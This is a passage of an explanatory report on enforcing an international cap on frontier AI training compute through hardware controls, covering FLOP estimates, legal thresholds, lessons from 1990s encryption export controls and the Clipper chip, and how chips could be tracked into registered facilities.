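# Enforcing a cap on frontier AI training compute through hardware

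## What a cap on training compute would restrict

A cap on training compute (processing power) forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations used in training is a rough predictor of how capable a model will be. Several groups of researchers have proposed such caps since 2025, mostly as part of an international agreement to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations.

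The proposals focus on hardware because training software is easy to copy and hard to stop at a border. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and only a handful of firms can make them.

### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The computer measures the error in the model's output on an example, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. A single request takes far less computation than a training run, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that requests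 from many users can eventually add up to much more.

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a large and varied dataset and picks up general knowledge. Developers then adapt the model in post-training. They may fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Generating these attempts takes a great deal of inference, or running of the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that such methods blur the boundaries between phases of a model's lifecycle and weaken the link between pre-training compute and capability. These methods also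 complicate enforcement, since a chip that appears only to be running a model may be helping to train one.

### Counting operations

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Total FLOP is like the distance a car has covered, and FLOP/s is like its speed. Proposals often express hardware speed in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used NVIDIA chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

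Anyone who knows the design of a language model can estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to produce a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. For a model with 20 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, C is 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit in the MIRI draft. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

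The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it would finish the example run in about four weeks. An inspector can make this calculation without seeing the model, and Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates as one way to verify what a developer has declared. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI (2025) includes a hardware-based approach like this, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that providers must keep records of the method they used.

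The time a training run takes to reach a cap also depends on the precision of its numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, both times would double. Their proposed treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can train faster but can't perform more operations under the cap.

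A harder problem is deciding which operations to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has the widest definition, capping all the computation behind a model's output. Its appendix counts training, data preparation and inference, including computation by any other AI model that supplied material, back to the last point where a human made a significant change. A cap of 10^27 FLOP under that definition is stricter than the same cap on pre-training alone.

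### Thresholds in law and proposed caps

Existing laws use training compute to trigger duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not create systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

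The United States set the first such threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* gives the order's threshold as 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's SB 53 also sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning, as a reader noted in a comment on MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

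None of these measures forbids a large run. A developer who crosses the line and meets the obligations may carry on, and may cross it again with a model ten times the size. A cap would make the run itself illegal. The main proposals set very different limits:

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Other hard limits | Oversight begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per training run | 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
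| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP behind any model output | 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (reporting) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (disputable, see below) | None | None |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The same comparison attributes a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But *Toward a Global Regime* cites 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing such a ceiling would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is closer to the European rule than to a ban.

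The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, and the two would forbid different things. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no AI system had used as much as 10^27 FLOP in training, so his limit allowed larger training runs than any completed by then. The MIRI limit is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and MIRI estimates that a run at its limit would cost around a million dollars. As a precedent for a ceiling below current levels, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

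The separate limit on post-training deals with models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using the published models, but a treaty could still stop people from improving them with another large training run. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

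MIRI prefers a number this low because it leaves a wide margin for error. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. Abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

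*The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute measures risk too imprecisely to be used for more than deciding which models to examine closely. Aguirre concedes much of this, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The imprecision matters more under a cap, which would prevent a harmless model from being built, than under a reporting rule, which would only create some paperwork. To reduce this problem, Scher and colleagues propose exemptions, so that their technical body could allow larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. They also pair the cap with restrictions on AI research, because better methods would let developers do more with the same compute.

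A low cap is also harder to enforce. On the assumptions used above, 1,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 100,000 of them would take about ten months to reach 10^27. MIRI acknowledges that the larger cluster is much easier to notice and that ease of monitoring favours a higher limit, but gives this little weight.

No state is known to have adopted a cap of either kind by early October 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. Its terms, as reported in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), concern internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The same month the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open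 a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue could lead to negotiations over a cap.

### Where control could apply

A government could enforce a cap by restricting code and model weights, for example by outlawing the publication of training software or the possession of certain trained models. But code and weights are files, and once a file is public, a government is unlikely to be able to recall every copy.

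A cap could also regulate who may own chips and where they may be kept. The MIRI draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Companies could still own their chips, and could keep using them remotely if the chips had to be moved.

The control can also be built into the chip. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, and chips that perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until they receive new permission. Such functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. The approaches can be combined. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at a declared facility would also read the training code before a run above 10^22 FLOP could start.

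A cap on training compute is hard to enforce through hardware because the act it forbids is running software. The same chips can serve a chatbot's users in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, and both jobs consist largely of the same multiplications. Owning the chips therefore does not violate the cap, and if the facility is registered, owning them is not evidence of a violation either.

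Hardware rules can physically prevent a prohibited training run by denying a group the chips it needs. A group with only 16 H100s could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP, but it would need two years of uninterrupted computation even under the favourable assumptions in the MIRI calculation. Cutting the power also works, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown of a facility as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. A chip that blocked computation beyond its licence would also prevent a violation, provided its owner could not disable the function.

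Elsewhere, the rules supply information. An authority learns where the chips are from registration and, with varying confidence, what they are doing from inspection. Someone must then act on that information, and detection will not deter a government that has decided to break the cap openly. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The draft relies on diplomacy and economic sanctions to deal with overt violations and, if those fail, on other states' willingness to disrupt the project themselves.

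## How chips differ from encryption as something to control

From the 1970s until 2000, the United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, and critics of AI controls cite the attempt as a warning. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a post by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives it as an example of a state using national security to override individual rights. Supporters of a training cap argue instead that the government failed because it was trying to control information, whereas a cap would control machines.

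### The encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends largely on the length of the key, measured in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper would have to try. The US government put cryptography on the United States Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption at home, but posting an encryption program on the internet, where foreigners could download it, counted as an export.

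In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might require export licences. The inventors of RSA, a method that lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, published it anyway. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites the failed attempt to restrict RSA as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern.

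In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong email encryption. Copies reached other countries almost at once. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a printed book. The export rules did not cover books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software. The State Department had earlier allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

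The controls did affect commercial software. Companies that wanted to sell one product worldwide weakened its encryption to qualify for export. Netscape offered foreign users a browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days by trying possible keys on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Foreign firms could sell stronger products, and a 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. According to *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by the American policy institute CEPA, foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended.

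President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules in late 1996. Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the remaining controls. Companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to almost every country after a single technical review, and anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government.

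### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip is a harder case for supporters of a cap, because the government tried to use it to control encryption through hardware. The White House announced the chip in April 1993. The NSA had designed it for devices such as secure telephones, and it encrypted calls with a strong, classified algorithm. To let the authorities listen in, two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's unique key. The scheme was voluntary, and the government hoped that its own purchases would make the chip a standard.

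At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The block contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's unique key, as well as the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Investigators with legal authority could read the serial number, obtain the two halves of the unique key and use them to recover the key for the call. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the block was valid, and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.

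Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way around this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks and test them on a chip until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the prototype card Blaze used. The receiving chip would accept the false block and decrypt the message normally, but investigators who opened the block would find nothing useful. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, though less so for email or stored files. The finding damaged confidence in the chip, but the designers could have repaired the error, since a longer checksum would have made the method much harder.

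The Clipper chip's other weakness, which the government could not fix, was that anyone who wanted to keep a conversation from the authorities could encrypt it with software instead. PGP and other strong encryption programs already ran on ordinary personal computers. A user could also encrypt a message in software before passing it through a Clipper device, so investigators who recovered the Clipper key would find another layer of encryption. Few people outside the government bought the devices, and the scheme had effectively failed by 1996. NVIDIA later cited it in arguing against kill switches in AI chips.

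The Clipper case suggests testing any hardware control by whether people can get the restricted function without the restricted hardware. People could encrypt without a Clipper chip, so even a perfectly designed one would have controlled only those who chose to use it.

### Applying the test to training

In a narrow sense training fails the test too, because it consists of ordinary arithmetic that any computer can do. But frontier training requires far more arithmetic than encryption does. A personal computer of the 1990s could encrypt an email in moments. A processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need more than 30,000 years to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand H100s would need about a month.

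In *The Chip, Not the Code*, an essay on chip restrictions, the commentator Gretzinger writes that encryption is mathematics, which costs nothing to reproduce, while training requires physical chips that someone can count and withhold. He also claims, wrongly, that training cannot work across ordinary internet connections; several groups have trained language models that way. But a group that spreads training over many sites still has to own, rent or borrow enough chips.

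Whether training passes the test in practice therefore depends on how much other hardware is available. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that American export controls on AI chips assume that the authorities can stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide no means of doing either. A cap that relied on limits built into new chips would have a similar gap, because accelerators sold earlier would lack the limits. People avoiding the cap could use those older chips, as people avoiding Clipper used PGP.

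A cap also has to succeed more completely than the encryption controls did. Those controls were still of some use to the authorities when a minority had PGP, because weak encryption in exported browsers left many other users exposed. Under a cap, a single group that trained a prohibited model and published it could supply everyone else. The cap's advantage is that any such group would first need many machines.

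### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues, researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, make the general case for governing AI through hardware. They identify four properties that make computing power easier to control than the other inputs to AI.

Large-scale training is detectable because it often requires thousands of specialised chips in one place, with a lot of electricity and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4, each probably drawing more than 100 megawatts. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so finding a large one does not show what its computers are doing.

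Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has them can stop others from using them. A cloud provider can close a customer's account, and an owner who discovers a hacker can cut off the connection. Chips are also what economists call rivalrous. Because a chip has a fixed speed, one person's use leaves less capacity for others. A downloaded paper is neither excludable nor rivalrous. Any number of people can read it, and deleting the original leaves the copies untouched, which Sastry and colleagues call the copy problem.

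Chips are also quantifiable. Officials can count them, and manufacturers publish their speed, their memory and the rate at which they exchange data. The paper contrasts chips with talent. Nobody has a reliable unit for a research team's ability, and civil liberties limit how far a government may monitor or restrict people.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. When the paper was written, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

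Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on each property:

| Property | Algorithms | Data | Trained model | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Excludability | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Quantifiability | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Supply chain concentration | Medium | Low | High | High |

These ratings are relative, and they are the judgement of researchers who argue that compute is important. They support controlling chips rather than code, but they do not show that controlling chips is enough to enforce a cap. For instance, the high rating for quantifiability describes what an inspector could measure, but Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

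The supply chain could also become less concentrated as other countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is already getting shorter, and that the controls a treaty would most need could take years to develop and distribute.

The trained model has the most uneven ratings in the table. Supply is concentrated because only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, and a developer can keep the weights private, so a model is fairly easy to control while one company holds the only copy. But a model is hard to detect, and the company's control depends on keeping the weights secret.

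### Why a cap has to act before training ends

The weights of a model with 20 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up about 40 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card. A thief or an employee could copy them in minutes, and the developer could publish them. Anyone who receives a copy needs only enough hardware to run the model, not the hardware used to train it.

The United States briefly tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which combined new limits on chip exports with the first American export control on weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. It made exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain close allies.

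The rule did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best published one. The department had little choice, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. The control would therefore have weakened each time someone published a more capable model, and a developer could have exempted its own model by publishing it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries that faced limits on chip purchases. Companies never had to comply with the framework's controls on weights, so the decision is not evidence that such controls fail in practice.

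Sastry and colleagues give two reasons that rules on the use of models cannot replace rules on their development. One person can run a copy of a model on relatively little hardware, so an authority would struggle to find every copy, especially if criminals or a hostile state had stolen the weights. A small amount of use can also cause great harm. If a model designs a dangerous virus for one user, the design can spread as easily as the weights, even if nobody else ever runs the model. A company could cause serious harm with a model that it uses only internally.

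Timing therefore matters for a cap. An authority that finds an illegal stock of chips a year late can still seize the chips, but seizing them after a prohibited training run does not remove the resulting model. Developers also save copies of the weights during training in case of hardware failure, so an operator whose machines are shut down 95% of the way through a run may still have a nearly finished model.

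### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a longtime scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that governments cannot regulate AI hardware separately from the rest of computing. In his view, what people call AI is a set of computing applications that depend on the same devices, networks, data and software as everything else digital. A government that wanted to control AI would therefore have to control semiconductors, cloud providers, software and much of the internet. He warns that this would do great harm to free expression and competition, and would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree.

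Mueller applied the argument to a pause in AI development in a later article for the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, which the Internet Governance Project quotes. He argues that a pause would need every government and computer company to take part, but many have reasons not to. Rival states would also be reluctant to let one another inspect their most advanced technology, and even if inspectors could reliably detect violations, nobody could force a large and powerful state to comply. He writes that a successful pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

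A regulator can distinguish training from ordinary computing by scale, even though the operations may be the same. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips made for data centres, and they recommend leaving small-scale AI computing, and all computing unrelated to AI, outside the controls. This would exempt phones and laptops, as well as the many ordinary programs that use AI techniques on modest hardware. The researchers expect the most powerful models to need large groups of closely connected chips, and most of the chips suitable for this are in a fairly small number of data centres.

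The strength of this reply depends on the threshold. A rule that covered only clusters of 100,000 H100s would affect a handful of companies. The MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or two standard servers, would also cover universities, hospitals and many ordinary businesses. If developers learn to train across many small sites, or to get the same results with fewer operations, an authority would have to lower its threshold to keep the cap effective. Each reduction would bring the system closer to the general control of computing that Mueller describes.

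The reply does not answer his point about powerful states, as Scher and colleagues accept, because no property of chips can force a government to give them up.

### Restricting publication and restricting machines

American law treats control of code and control of machines differently, mainly because of two lawsuits over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals panel ruled in his favour. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which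 American courts almost never permit. The rules gave officials nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed the export rules in 2000, which removed most of the dispute. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it were.

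*Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, began when Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but would need a licence to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it also recognised that code makes computers do things, so a government may regulate code if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

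Neither case settles how courts would treat model weights. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, while a file of 20 billion numbers communicates very little to a human reader. A ban on publishing research into better training methods would be much closer to what Bernstein challenged, and the MIRI draft restricts research in addition to imposing its cap.

A rule about who may own a cluster of chips, or where they may keep it, does not require anyone to seek permission before publishing an idea. American governments already license the possession of explosives and radioactive material. Chip owners could make other constitutional arguments, such as demanding compensation if the government took their hardware or objecting to inspections without a warrant. The government can meet those claims by paying compensation and obtaining warrants.

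Limits on hardware could still raise free speech objections. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, because a burden on the tools of publishing can be a burden on the press. A developer might argue that a compute cap similarly burdens people who express themselves with AI. The comparison is weak if the cap depends on the size of a training run and not on who is speaking or what they say, and courts generally uphold rules on conduct that affect speech only incidentally. No court has yet considered a training cap.

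### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have begun to protect computer ownership by law, starting with Montana. Its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes their rights to property and free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

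The act defines "computational resources" very broadly to cover hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning, so it protects code and chips by the same standard. A compelling interest must be of the highest order in protecting the public, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. Examples of such interests include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances that data centres create for their neighbours. The act also requires companies that let AI systems control critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market policy group in Michigan, also describes a requirement for a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text contains no such requirement.

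Other states have not followed as quickly as supporters hoped. New Hampshire's House of Representatives passed a right-to-compute bill by voice vote in March 2026, after a committee had backed it 15 to 0. The docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows that the state Senate referred the bill for further study on 14 May. *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), a page by the voter information group Citizens Count, lists the bill as not having become law. A separate group of New Hampshire legislators has tried to add the right to the state constitution.

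An Ohio House committee approved a right-to-compute bill with amendments on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by mid-August, according to the state's page for *House Bill 392*. As introduced, the bill explicitly protected the lawful "possession of a computational resource", in the words of the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. In January 2026, South Carolina legislators introduced a bill modelled on Montana's. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also mentions a bill in South Dakota and one in Idaho that failed in committee.

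These laws would do little to stop a national cap. Montana's applies only to state and local government and expressly does not override federal law, which prevails over state law under the US Constitution. If Congress made training above 10^24 FLOP a crime, such a run would also no longer be a "lawful purpose". The laws matter more where enforcement depends on states and cities. Without a federal rule, a Montana county that wanted to make owners of small clusters register them would first have to show that the requirement was necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work.

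## Tracing chips into registered facilities and finding the rest

An authority can check what a chip is doing only if it knows where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: getting newly made chips into monitored facilities, finding the chips that already exist, and stopping anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored chips. They think enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips.

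### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are easier to control because so few firms make them. An AI accelerator consists of a processor, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of fast memory, which supply it with data. Several companies make the parts, and the finished chip may change hands more than once before anyone switches it on.

Besides NVIDIA, the leading American designers of AI chips are AMD, Google and Amazon. Google develops its chips with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Tracking has to start at the factory, because before that a chip is only a design file.

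TSMC prints the processors onto silicon wafers with ASML's machines. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. But the most advanced plants mainly serve other customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

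Inspectors would also need to know who was really buying each wafer. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC component, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made a matching part for Sophgo, another Chinese designer, and then stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging goes into AI chips. Even after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity in 2025, the four American designers took 80 to 85% of that capacity.

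This makes packaging a good place to start counting. Almost everything that passes through is a nearly complete AI chip, and no other packager matches TSMC's scale. But a count that started there would miss parts already shipped elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls blocked such sales. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments could supply about 875,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring earlier, where firms make the memory and the processors, and follow both through packaging, testing and assembly.

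Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A registry that covered those five companies' data centres would include most of the world's capacity. It would also have to cover warehouses, where chips may be stored before they are installed. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build the chips into servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip company may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, and that the chips can take weeks or months more to start running.

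### What a registry would record

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have to register its large clusters with the treaty's technical body within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

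A serial number helps only if nobody can transfer it to another chip. Engineers have suggested identifying chips by tiny, random manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. Nobody has yet settled on a cheap way to do this for every AI chip.

Public data fall well short of such a register. Epoch's figures show which companies own chips, but not who uses them or, usually, where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all their computing power, so Epoch attributes the chips they use to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

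The draft would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Members could normally sell finished chips to one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

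Koopmanschap and Barten think a system like this would be technically sufficient today, because governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. They don't consider legal and commercial obstacles, which would be considerable. The four American designers spent about $52 billion on chip components alone in 2025, and a halt would affect many of the world's most valuable companies.

Thieves could still take chips in transit, and they would need fewer under a lower cap. Secret chip factories are a less immediate concern. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a factory capable of making frontier AI chips too large and complex to build covertly today. They expect that smaller factories, if they became useful to a violator, would still be easier to find than the data centres using the chips.

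### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on the same job.

Two standard servers with eight H100s each hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but adding a third in the same building would bring in all three. A single cabinet of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system qualifies. A company with 16 H100s in each of two cities would not have to register them unless it connected the sites at high speed or used them together.

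Twenty-five gigabits per second is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. The aim was to keep ordinary people from breaking the rule by accident. But developers can also train over slower connections. The definition forbids this if the combined network is large enough, though an inspector who found one small site might be unable to prove that it was part of a network. MIRI later added a memory limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, to make such networks harder to assemble.

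Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would reach the threshold. Owners below it could keep their chips anywhere without registering them, but could not pool them into a larger cluster, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect that registering the clusters would leave few chips unaccounted for.

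Large data centres could usually stay where they were, with monitoring equipment added. Owners just above the threshold would face more disruption, because the plan would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared facilities and leave the owners with remote access. Governments could subsidise the owners' electricity or buy the chips outright. Scher and colleagues do not consider the move especially onerous, because cloud customers already work this way, but it might not suit a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records on the premises.

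The threshold is 16 partly because of limits on what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues expect even this threshold to be hard to enforce, and say the treaty's technical body might still have to lower it, perhaps to eight.

### Which chips to count

The United States has tried several ways of deciding which chips are powerful enough to put under export controls. NVIDIA responded to successive rules by making new chips that fell just outside them.

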